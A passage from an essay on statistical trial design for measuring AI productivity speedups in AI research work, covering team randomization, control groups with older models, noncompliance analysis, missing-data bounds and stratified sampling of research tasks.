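Here m is the number of people per team, and ρ is the share of the total variation in results that lies between teams. For teams of 8 with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7, so the trial needs 1.7 times as many people. A trial that needed 96 people when randomizing individuals would need about 163 when randomizing teams, or 21 teams. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.1 and the trial would need 38 teams. A high ρ is plausible in a lab where one team trains large models and another studies how they work internally.

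Adding more people to the same teams hardly helps. A trial with k teams gives at most as much information as k ÷ ρ independent people, however large the teams are. Ten teams with a ρ of 0.1 give no more information than 100 independent people, even if each team has a thousand members.

Suppose a lab has ten teams of eight, and its engineers' task times vary as much as those in Google's trial. If the lab randomized all 80 people individually and measured a speedup of 1.25x, the confidence interval would run from about 0.92x to 1.70x. If it randomized the ten teams instead, the 80 people would provide only as much information as 47 people randomized individually. The interval would widen to about 0.79x to 1.99x, which includes both a clear slowdown and a near doubling of speed.

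With even fewer teams, the trial may not be able to give a convincing answer. There are only 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. Even if AI had no effect, random assignment would give it to the three fastest teams one time in 20, and to the three slowest just as often. The most extreme result possible would therefore occur by luck 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the figure falls to about 3%.

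A lab can recover some precision by measuring each team's speed before the trial, pairing similar teams and giving AI to one team in each pair. But however the lab assigns teams, they can still affect each other through a codebase or a pool of chips that the whole lab shares.

### Varying the share of each team that gets AI

A larger company could measure spillover directly by first randomizing the share of each team that gets AI, then choosing the people at random. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) analyse such designs in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*. Suppose a company assigns shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, with these invented results:

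| Share of team with AI | Average task time without AI | Average task time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | |
| 50% | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| 100% | | 5 hours |

Within the mixed teams, the speedup appears to be 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5x. But people without AI are an hour faster in mixed teams than in teams with no AI, so they are benefiting from their colleagues' access. People with AI are also faster when the whole team has it. Comparing teams with no AI to teams where everyone has it gives 10 ÷ 5, or 2x, which includes the spillover within teams.

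However, this design needs many teams. A lab with ten teams would have only three or four at each share, too few to separate spillover from ordinary differences between teams.

### Switching teams between conditions

A lab can switch each team between AI and no AI from one period to the next, in a random order, instead of comparing different teams. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2023) shows how to plan and analyse such trials. Each team serves as its own control, so lasting differences between teams cancel out. Ten teams observed for eight two-week periods give 80 team-periods to compare instead of ten teams. These provide less information than 80 independent teams would, because work done with AI in one period can carry over into the next.

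If the whole lab switches at once, everyone who shares the review queue, the codebase and the chips is in the same condition. Apart from carry-over between periods, this gives the comparison the lab wants, between everyone having AI and no one having it. But the lab is now randomizing periods rather than people or teams, and a sixteen-week experiment with two-week periods has only four periods with AI and four without. Few companies would give up AI for eight weeks, though more might accept using an older model as the control condition.

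### Staggering a rollout

In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the AI, but in a random order. *Design and Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) describes the statistics. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. Without randomization, a lab might start with the teams keenest to try a new model, which would introduce a selection effect.

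Suppose a lab has twelve teams and gives three more of them access to the AI every two weeks, starting in week 3. It can compare three teams that have the AI with nine that don't in weeks 3 and 4, six with six in weeks 5 and 6, and nine with three in weeks 7 and 8. From week 9, every team has the AI. The lab has to compare teams within the same week, because a deadline or a new batch of chips could change the whole lab's pace.

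A trial like the rollout at the electronics manufacturer may reveal little if it moves too fast. All 3,054 developers had access within about six weeks, and the interval for the effect ran from a 30% fall in output to a 138% rise. A slower rollout would give people time to learn the tool and finish work with it, but it would also give the teams still waiting more time to pick up code and methods from those who had started.

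For a lab with about a dozen teams, a staggered rollout is probably the most realistic way to randomize teams, since it delays access to a new tool rather than taking away one people already have. With so few teams, the confidence interval will be wide, so the rollout is better used to check a trial that randomizes tasks than to replace it. If the rollout's estimated effect were much larger or smaller than the task trial's, the lab would have reason to look for spillover, or for gains that single tasks don't capture.

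## What should the control group work with?

The obvious control is no AI, because the trial then measures the full speedup that AI provides. METR's early-2025 trial used this control, and developers mostly complied. By early 2026, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR no longer trusted the comparison. A company can try harder to keep an AI-free control, or it can give the control group an older model and measure only the speedup from using a newer one.

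### How METR lost its AI-free control

METR's follow-up trial began in August 2025 with the same basic procedure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the results had become unreliable.

METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who worked in 143 code repositories and had a median of 10 years' experience. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

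By then, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source developers. More of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Many of those who did take part held back some of their tasks. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and another developer finished none of them.

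The pay cut probably made this worse. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI, but the trial can't separate the two causes because both changed at once.

The measured speedups were only 1.22x for the ten returning developers and 1.04x for the new recruits. METR thinks these are probably lower bounds, since the missing developers expected the most from AI and the missing tasks were ones where developers expected it to help most. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

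This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. In the early-2025 trial, they misjudged the average effect badly but were better at ranking tasks. An outside reanalysis of the follow-up data found a similar pattern. AI reduced time by 6% (a 1.06x speedup) across the whole sample. It reduced time by 12% (1.14x) on tasks where developers had forecast savings of at least an hour, and by 5% (1.05x) on the rest. This is weak support for the assumption, because the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly for its larger contrast and did not estimate the uncertainty.

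The same reanalysis tried to correct for the missing work by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. The corrected estimate was a 20% reduction in time, or a 1.25x speedup. But this method can't account for gains larger than any in the sample, such as the 10x speedup that one developer expected on tasks held back from the trial.

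METR's *Progress Report* (2026) treats the data as a sign that recent models materially speed developers up. Both confidence intervals include 1x (no speedup), so they don't show this on their own. The case for a material speedup therefore depends on the selection effects, which probably hide some of the gain, though nobody knows how much.

The trial had other problems that METR considered less severe. Some developers chose different types of task when they had agents, or produced work of different quality. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their times hard to report.

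### How withheld tasks shrink the speedup

Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, four of them would take 2 hours each and the other six would take 8 hours each. All ten would take 100 hours by hand and 56 with AI, a speedup of 1.79x. If she keeps the four tasks that suit AI best out of the trial, the remaining tasks each take 10 hours by hand and 8 with AI, so the trial measures a speedup of 1.25x. Completing more of these tasks or assigning them fairly at random wouldn't change that result.

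Withholding tasks can also hide progress between models. Suppose a new model cuts two more of her tasks to 2 hours. The true speedup rises to 100 ÷ 44, or 2.27x. But she now withholds those two tasks as well, so the trial again measures 1.25x. If staff become less willing to work without AI as models improve, a company that repeats this trial for each new model could wrongly conclude that AI has stopped improving.

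Unfinished tasks cause a similar bias after the coin flip. Suppose six AI-free tasks would take 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 hours, an average of 5, and similar tasks average 2.5 hours with AI, so the true speedup is 2x. If the engineer gives up on the 10-hour task, the other five average 4 hours, and the measured speedup is only 1.6x. Adjusting for forecasts wouldn't help if she had forecast the same time for all six.

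### Keeping some work AI-free

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Participants can more easily give up AI for an afternoon than for half of their work over several months. Experimenters can also watch them more closely and set the tasks themselves, so that participants can't withhold any.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomized study of this type, with five of its authors as participants. The task was to reproduce a result from a published paper using its code and data. Each person worked on ten papers, five by hand and five with an AI agent. Two or three people worked on each of the 20 papers, at least one by hand and at least one with the agent. With this design, the analysis can account for differences in paper difficulty and individual speed without anyone having to forecast times.

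The same five authors selected the papers. They assessed candidates from a random sample in a random order, which made it harder to favour papers that suited the agent. But they knew the study's purpose and may have cared about its result. An AI company could instead recruit engineers who had no part in designing the trial and no stake in the model.

Short sessions don't capture some of the ways AI helps researchers. For example, an engineer with agents may start several lines of work on Monday and keep only the best by Friday, which she can't do in a four-hour session on an assigned task.

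### Requiring employees to take part

An AI company, unlike METR, could also make participation part of the job. Telling employees to work without AI for a day would be an ordinary instruction in the sense that employers routinely decide which tools their staff may use, and often ban some for security reasons.

But a trial is also research on people, and under research ethics, participants should normally be able to refuse or leave without penalty. Employees may find it hard to refuse even when a manager says the trial is voluntary. The trial would also record how long each engineer takes without AI, and a manager could use those times in performance reviews or layoff decisions. At a minimum, someone outside the engineers' chain of management should hold the individual records, and the company should promise in writing not to use them to judge anyone. The company should also exempt people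 who need AI because of a disability, such as an engineer who dictates code because typing hurts. It should settle these exemptions before assigning conditions, so that they don't remove people from only one group.

Engineers who were required to take part could still withhold tasks, secretly use AI or give up on AI-free work. They might also resent the requirement and work slowly without AI, which would make the measured speedup too large.

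A better compromise is probably to let people choose whether to join, but not which of their tasks to include. Volunteers could agree in advance that, for two days a month, the company will draw their tasks from the team's backlog and randomly assign each one to a condition. The volunteers would still differ from the people who declined, but the company could compare the two groups by seniority, type of work and past use of AI.

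### Estimating the time without AI

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes replacing the no-AI control group with an estimate. Experimenters would estimate how long a fixed set of tasks takes people without AI, then time engineers doing those tasks with the latest model. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take 80 hours without AI.

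Any error in the estimate makes the speedup wrong by the same factor. If an engineer with AI finishes the interpreter in 4 hours, an estimate of 80 hours by hand gives a speedup of 20x, but if the work would really have taken 40 hours, the speedup is only 10x. The early-2025 developers couldn't reliably judge how long their own tasks would have taken without AI, even just after finishing them, so estimates for an 80-hour project deserve little trust unless someone checks a sample of them by doing the work without AI.

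Estimates of unaided time matter less for comparing models. If engineers need 4 hours for a task with one model and 2 with the next, they are twice as fast with the newer model, whether the task would take them 40 hours or 80 unaided.

### Giving the control group an older model

The control group can also use an older model. In the fixed-task pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026, the control group used Claude Opus 4.6 and the treatment group used Claude Fable 5, which was about four months newer. The newer model gave a 1.8x speedup in active human time, which excludes waits for agents or compute.

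Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold the work that suited AI best. METR also compared how long each group took to reach the same level of performance, the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, so neither group could look faster by doing a worse job.

The ratio can depend on the target, however. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run at first. People with the older model cut this to 30 minutes after 4 hours of work and to 24 minutes after 8 hours. People with the newer model cut it to 30 minutes after 3 hours and to 24 minutes after 4.4 hours. The newer model's speedup is 1.33x for the 30-minute target and 1.8x for the 24-minute target. A company using this method should therefore publish both groups' performance over the whole period, as well as the ratio at the end.

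The pilot is preliminary evidence. It covered one task, and METR describes its research notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

### What a comparison between models can show

The speedup over no AI follows from a simple identity:

speedup of new model over no AI = (speedup of new model over old model) × (speedup of old model over no AI)

The pilot estimates only Fable 5's speedup relative to Opus 4.6, which was 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, Fable 5's speedup over no AI would also be 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, it would be 3.6x. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as AI did in the early-2025 trial, it would be 1.5x. So 1.8x is a lower bound on the speedup over no AI only if Opus 4.6 didn't slow people down.

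The missing number has to come from the same type of people doing the same task. Multiplying 1.8x by the 1.22x from METR's returning developers would be wrong, because those developers used different tools on their own open-source projects.

METR describes the pilot as a test of a method for measuring researcher uplift, but both groups had AI access. The 1.8x is therefore the effect of an AI upgrade on one task, rather than on a researcher's whole job.

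Before giving its researchers a new model, a company may still most want to know how much faster they would work with it than with their current one. Comparing the two models also works on tasks that nobody would finish without AI, for which the speedup over no AI isn't clearly defined.

If the company also wants to measure the speedup over no AI, it could add a small AI-free group to the same fixed-task trial and pay its members well for short sessions. The other participants would use the old or new model. The AI-free times would be imprecise, but they would at least apply to the same tasks. Multiplying the speedup ratios from several generations of models would be less reliable, because each ratio has its own error.

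### A natural experiment with an older model

A US export control directive accidentally created a comparison between models in ordinary work. It suspended access to Fable 5 for all customers on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, and access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5. During the suspension, most of their pull requests named Opus 4.8.

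Hua compared changes in these developers' results with changes among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This *difference-in-differences* analysis assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the suspension. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This study and METR's pilot measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the pilot's 1.8x. The merge rate doesn't show how long the work took. It also had little room to rise, because projects already merged more than 90% of these developers' pull requests within a week. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly showed that the author considered the work finished. The older model was also newer in this study, which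 used Opus 4.8, than in METR's pilot, which used Opus 4.6.

Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. If so, trials of the same two models could find a ratio close to 1x on ordinary tasks but a much larger one on an open-ended optimization problem. Hua's data can't confirm that time ratios follow this pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the pilot's 1.8x would hold across a researcher's normal work.

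The study also suggests that people may tolerate being in a control group that uses an older model. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, but only 27% did in the two weeks after access returned. Many developers evidently found another model good enough, though differences in speed or usage limits may also have influenced them. They might object more to a model several generations old.

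A company would have to keep both models and the software around them fixed. Hua notes that a fault in Claude Code in April 2026 affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 for several days. The newer model may also not do all of the treatment group's work. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, one in five runs with Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. The company should log which model produced each response. If the older model did some of the treatment group's work, the measured ratio would apply to the product the company's researchers use, but not to the newer model alone.

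### Encouraging people instead of restricting them

A company that doesn't want to take any tool away could use a *randomized encouragement* design. Everyone can use any model, but the company randomly chooses who gets a reminder, a training session or extra usage credits for the new one.

Suppose encouraged engineers use the new model on 80% of their tasks and the others use it on 60%. Tasks take 4.8 hours on average in the encouraged group and 5 in the other. Encouragement therefore saved 0.2 hours per task, but it changed the choice of model on only a fifth of tasks. The same division that corrects for contamination gives a saving of 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or one hour, on each of those tasks. In general:

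effect among compliers = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in share using the AI

*Compliers* are the people or tasks for which the assignment determines whether anyone uses the AI. The formula assumes that encouragement never makes anyone less likely to use the AI and that it affects the outcome only by changing AI use. A training session could violate the second assumption if it also taught engineers a better way to organise their code. A short reminder would be safer but would probably change fewer people's AI use.

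Weak encouragement greatly increases the number of tasks the trial needs. If it changes the choice of model on only a fifth of tasks, the standard error becomes five times as large, so the trial would need about 25 times as many tasks to be as precise as one in which everyone followed their assignment.

To measure the speedup over working without AI, a company could instead offer engineers a bonus for doing randomly chosen tasks by hand. Engineers could decline, and they would mostly accept for tasks where AI saves them little time, so the estimate would leave out the tasks where AI helps most, just as METR's trial did. Larger bonuses would bring in more of those tasks. If the company randomized the size of the bonus, it could check whether the estimated speedup grew as more engineers accepted.

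### Analysing a trial when people break the rules

Even in a trial with firm restrictions, some people will use the AI when they shouldn't. Suppose a company randomly assigns 200 tasks, half to AI and half to no AI. In each condition, 50 tasks are tedious and take 10 hours by hand or 2 with AI. The other 50 are delicate and take 4 hours either way. Tasks would average 7 hours by hand and 3 with AI, so the true speedup is 2.33x. But engineers use AI anyway on 20 of the tedious control tasks.

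| Method | Average without AI or in control | Average with AI or in treatment | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare by assignment | 5.4 hours | 3 hours | 1.8x |
| Drop the control tasks that used AI | 6.25 hours | 3 hours | 2.08x |
| Compare by actual use | 6.25 hours | 2.83 hours | 2.21x |
| Estimate the effect among compliers | 6.25 hours | 3.25 hours | 1.92x |
| True speedup if everyone had complied | 7 hours | 3 hours | 2.33x |

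*Analysis by assignment*, often called intention-to-treat analysis, counts every task under the condition it was randomly assigned. It measures the effect of this trial's rules as people actually followed them, which here is only 1.8x.

Dropping the 20 tasks gives a result closer to the truth here only because engineers broke the rules on tedious tasks. If they had used AI on 20 of the delicate tasks instead, the remaining control tasks would average 7.75 hours and the measured speedup would be 2.58x, which is too high. Comparing tasks by whether engineers actually used AI has the same weakness, because the engineers' choices again determine which tasks are in each group.

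The complier estimate keeps the comparison fair by leaving out the same type of task from both conditions. In the control condition, engineers broke the rules by using AI on 20 tasks, which took 40 hours in total. Because of random assignment, the treatment condition should contain about 20 tasks of the same type. Subtracting 40 hours for them from the 300 hours in that condition leaves 260 hours for 80 tasks, an average of 3.25 hours. The 80 control tasks that engineers did by hand averaged 6.25 hours, so the speedup is 1.92x. This is correct for those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saved on the tasks engineers refused to do without it.

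Partial use also affects comparisons between models. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but developers with access used the model for only about half of their pull requests. For pull requests that used Fable 5, the estimate was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0, nearly twice as wide as the interval for access.

A company should decide before the trial which estimate will be its main result. Analysis by assignment is the safest choice because it needs the fewest assumptions. The company can report the complier estimate next to it, along with the share of tasks in each condition on which people used the AI.

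### Putting bounds on missing results

Analyzing tasks by their assigned condition requires an outcome for every task, but nobody knows how long an abandoned task would have taken. Suppose 50 tasks are assigned to each condition. With AI, engineers finish all 50 in an average of 3 hours each. Without AI, they finish 40 in an average of 5 hours each and abandon the other 10. Comparing only the finished tasks gives a speedup of 1.67x.

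The company can calculate *bounds*, a range that covers every plausible value of the missing times. If the ten unfinished tasks would have taken between 1 and 20 hours each, the control average is between 4.2 and 8 hours. The speedup is therefore between 1.4x and 2.67x, before allowing for chance. Good records narrow this range. If engineers had already spent 4 hours on each unfinished task before giving up, the control average is at least 4.8 hours and the speedup at least 1.6x.

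Another method, called *trimming*, avoids guessing the missing times. It assumes that engineers would finish with AI any task that they could finish without it. Since they finished 80% of the control tasks, they would have finished about 40 of the 50 treatment tasks with or without AI. The company doesn't know which 40, so it calculates the speedup for both extremes. Suppose the ten longest AI tasks took 60 hours in total and the ten shortest took 10. Dropping the longest leaves an average of 2.25 hours and a speedup of 2.22x. Dropping the shortest leaves an average of 3.5 hours and a speedup of 1.43x. The true speedup is between these figures only for tasks that engineers would finish under either condition.

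Neither method can correct for tasks that people never submitted, unless the company knows what those tasks were. The engineer who withheld four of her ten tasks had a measured speedup of 1.25x on the other six, which would take 60 hours by hand and 48 with AI. If the company's issue tracker shows that the withheld tasks would take about 40 hours by hand, the speedup across all ten could not exceed 100 ÷ 48, or 2.08x, even if AI finished those four instantly. The company should therefore save a copy of each engineer's backlog before asking which tasks she wants to include.

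## Which research tasks should the trial include?

A saved backlog shows which tasks engineers hold back, but the company must still choose which kinds of work to include in the trial. AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others, so two careful trials of the same model can produce very different averages because they used different tasks.

### Real work or fixed tasks

The company can draw tasks from its backlog, as METR did with open-source developers. Or it can give everyone the same tasks, as Google did and as METR did in its pilot comparing two models.

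Backlog tasks are the work whose speedup the company wants to measure. They involve its own code and tools, and unwritten knowledge that models lack. They also add less work, because someone would have to do them anyway. But the tasks done with AI differ from those done without it, so a few unusually hard tasks in one condition can shift the result. The backlog also changes over time. If a company measures a speedup of 1.5x in March and 2x in September, the model may have improved, or the September tasks may have suited AI better.

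Fixed tasks are equally difficult in both conditions, and the company can score every result on one scale and give the same tasks to new people when the next model arrives. But people's speeds still vary widely, as they did in Google's trial, and an engineer can attempt each fixed task only once, whereas she could contribute a dozen tasks from her backlog.

The main weakness of fixed tasks is that they cover only part of research work. Experimenters tend to choose tasks with a clear score, such as making a script run faster, and AI may help less when the goal is vague. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) raises this concern about METR's assessment of Anthropic. The assessment found that benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, but research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

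The trial could include tasks the company has already finished. For example, the company could restore its codebase to the day before an engineer fixed a bug, then give that bug to colleagues who never worked on it, some with AI and some without. It would have to hide the original fix from the AI and check that the model wasn't trained on it.

For a first trial, most tasks should probably come from the backlog, because the company wants to measure the speedup of its own research. A few fixed or restored tasks would make the next trial easier to compare with the first.

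### A list of the work

To sample its work fairly, a company needs a *sampling frame*, a list of everything the sample could include. An issue tracker is a poor frame on its own, because engineers use it mainly for code. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, is a fuller starting point. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 US jobs that is too broad to be useful for AI research.

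The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Phase | Work it covers | Possible trial task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Recommend which of four experiments to scale up |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan an experiment on a new training method |
| Build | Code and datasets | Add a filter to the training data pipeline |
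| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Find out why a training run has stalled |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | Explain why a model's score fell on one benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write up a result for another team |

Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. A trial that drew tasks only from the Build phase would have this problem. The list shows which phases have no tasks in the trial.

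Epoch AI's list of sixty tasks is still a first draft, compiled from a literature review and brainstorming. A company should add an "other" category and look at what ends up there, because new kinds of work, such as supervising a dozen agents, may not fit any of the listed tasks.

### How uneven the effect may be

Six phases are also too coarse for some purposes. Epoch AI split a task further whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and figures from OpenAI suggest this rule is sensible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks researchers gave them. Between August 1 and October 18, 2026, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

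Task length also matters, because agents complete a smaller share of longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, although EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

None of these figures is a speedup. Suppose a task takes an engineer T hours by hand. She spends c hours prompting the agent and checking its work, and the agent succeeds on a share p of such tasks. If she redoes every failure from scratch, then on average:

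task speedup = T ÷ (c + (1 − p) × T)

For a three-hour task with a 79% success rate, the speedup is 2.65x if prompting and checking take half an hour, but only 1.14x if they take two hours. With a 25% success rate and ten minutes of prompting and checking, the speedup is 1.24x. So AI could save a larger share of the time on the type of task where it fails more often.

The formula also overstates the effect of failures, because engineers often rescue a struggling agent instead of starting again. OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. All the rates also describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which are probably the ones that suited agents best. The rates are a good reason to sample monitoring and serving code separately, but a trial has to measure the speedup on each.

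### Sampling each type of work

In *stratified sampling*, the company divides its list of tasks into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. Suppose one in twenty tasks on the list is a decision about what to work on. A simple random sample of 60 tasks would include three of these decisions on average, and about 5% of samples would include none. If the company made these decisions their own stratum, it could include ten in every sample of 60.

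Decisions would then make up a sixth of the sample but a twentieth of the list, so the company has to weight the results. The weights should reflect hours rather than the number of tasks. Otherwise, a ten-minute status update would count as much as a two-day investigation. If w is the share of human time that a stratum would take without AI, and s is the measured speedup in that stratum, the overall speedup is:

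overall speedup = 1 ÷ (sum of w ÷ s across all strata)

The choice of weights can change the answer a lot. In this invented example, the speedups in each phase come from a single trial. The first mix of work comes from the company's issue tracker, and the second from a full record of how its researchers spend their time. Each mix shows how 100 hours of work would be divided among the phases without AI.

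| Phase | Measured speedup | Tracker mix: hours without AI | Tracker mix: hours with AI | Full mix: hours without AI | Full mix: hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 1x | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Design | 1.25x | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Build | 2.5x | 60 | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| Run | 2x | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Analyze | 1.6x | 10 | 6.25 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Communicate | 1.25x | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | | 100 | 48.25 | 100 | 66.5 |

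The overall speedup is 2.07x for the tracker mix and 1.50x for the full mix. Both calculations are correct, but only the second covers the researchers' whole week. The company should publish the speedup for each phase next to the total so readers can apply other weights.

Weights also go out of date. In the full mix, decisions take 15 of 100 hours without AI, but 15 of 66.5 hours, or 23%, with it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If AI never sped up decisions, the overall speedup could not exceed 100 ÷ 15, or 6.7x, even if every other task became instant.

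### Where the weights come from

Time diaries are probably the best source for how researchers divide their time among the phases. For two weeks, the company could message researchers at random moments and ask which phase they are working on. Agent logs are much less suitable, because a researcher might spend all morning on a decision without an agent writing anything. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens (the units of text that models produce) into Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, but it may take up a larger share of researchers' time.

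If the company uses a diary kept today, it should multiply each stratum's speedup by its share of current time and add up the results, because the diary records hours with AI, while the formula above uses hours without it. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, at a 4x speedup, and four hours in meetings, at 1x. Her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5x. If the two four-hour blocks had instead been hours without AI, the same work would take five hours with AI, and the speedup would be 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6x.

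Weighting by human time has a precedent in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI R&D AI does. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that the ratings behind these figures come partly from Claude. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share doesn't measure speedup, because it leaves out how long the supervision takes and how much Claude helps with the other 74%.

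### Tasks that nobody would do without AI

People do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. METR used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken by hand. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. METR checked eight of one person's pull requests and found that the person would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time by hand. In Anthropic's staff survey, respondents said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without AI.

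Researchers would do some tasks only if they had AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks" when they would take a long time by hand but are worth little. Including them in the trial can greatly inflate the measured speedup. Suppose an engineer has seven tasks that she would do with or without AI, which take 20 hours in total by hand and 10 with AI. She also has three that she would do only with AI, such as building a nicer dashboard. Those three would take 30 hours in total by hand and 3 with AI. The speedup is 2x for the first seven tasks and 50 ÷ 13, or 3.85x, for all ten.

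Leaving out the three extra tasks has the opposite problem, because some of them may be valuable. A commenter on a Redwood Research post made this objection, arguing that measures of how much AI speeds up current work are of little use because they don't capture how AI changes what work a company does.

One solution is for the company to ask the engineer, before assignment, how many hours she would be willing to spend on each task by hand. If she would spend at most 8 hours in total on the three extra tasks, they are worth about 8 hours of her time, even though they would take 30 hours by hand. In her 13 hours with AI, she then produces work worth 28 hours, a ratio of 2.15x. This is a rough measure of value rather than a task speedup, so the company should report it separately and keep the 2x as its main result. It also shouldn't assign the extra tasks to the control group, since the engineer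 would have to spend 30 hours on work she doesn't think is worth that much time.

### Long projects

A two-month project is too long for most trials, so experimenters will want to split it into pieces. But splitting a project is some of the hardest work, and a trial of the separate pieces leaves out both that work and the work of combining them. Suppose a project takes an engineer 40 hours without AI: 5 to plan, 25 to write ten pieces of code and 10 to combine them. With AI, the pieces take 10 hours, but planning still takes 5, and combining takes 12 because she didn't write the code. The whole project takes 27 hours, a speedup of 1.48x, while a trial of the pieces alone would measure a speedup of 2.5x.

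Splitting can also lead a trial to underestimate the speedup, because it prevents engineers from running several agents at once. The METR staff member with the highest estimated speedup averaged at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. A sample of seven is too small to show that the extra agents caused the higher speedup, but METR concluded that its trials, in which participants worked on one issue at a time, may understate what AI can do. It suggests letting participants work on several issues at once, or giving them larger ones.

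A company could put a few whole projects of one or two weeks in a separate stratum and randomize each project as a unit. If it must split a project, it should do so before assignment and include planning and final assembly as tasks.

### Choosing a research direction

Decisions about what to research are the hardest tasks to include. A researcher may choose an experiment in an hour and learn only months later whether she chose well, so the time she spent choosing is a poor measure of whether AI helped.

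In the 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants unanimously predicted that automation over the next five years would focus on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. There are signs that AI is starting to help more with this other work. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed at OpenAI said the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised agents' judgment, however, and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed.

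Past research decisions can serve as test tasks. The company could give a researcher the results that a team had before it chose which training method to scale up, and ask her to recommend a method within two hours, with or without AI. The company already knows how the team's choice turned out, though perhaps not what the alternatives would have achieved. Participants must not remember the outcome, and the AI must not have access to it.

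If the company can't include these decisions at all, it should say so and show how much they could change the result. In the full mix above, the speedup on everything except decisions is 85 ÷ 51.5, or 1.65x. If AI doesn't help with decisions, the speedup on the full mix is 1.50x.

### Tasks that need scarce compute

A trial can easily miss large training runs, because a run may wait a week for chips and finish after the trial ends. If the company keeps only the tasks that finish in time, it selects for work that needs little compute, which AI may speed up more or less than other work.

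The company should record each candidate task's compute needs and reserve the chips before assigning the task to be done with or without AI. The compute limit should be the same in both conditions. Without a limit, an engineer with AI might finish sooner by running ten experiments instead of thinking carefully and running two. The time saved could be a real benefit, but part of it would come from the extra chips. Experimenters can also run a task on a smaller model, as long as they report the result as a speedup on small experiments.

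### Drawing the sample

The company can then choose tasks in this order:

1. Copy the issue tracker, experiment queue and project plans on a set date. Use the time diaries to find work that none of them list.
2. For each task, write down what counts as finished, the phase, the compute it needs and a forecast of the time without AI. Record whether anyone would do it by hand.
3. Fix the strata, their weights and the allowed reasons for excluding a task.
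4. Have someone outside the research teams, with no stake in the model, draw the sample at random from each stratum.
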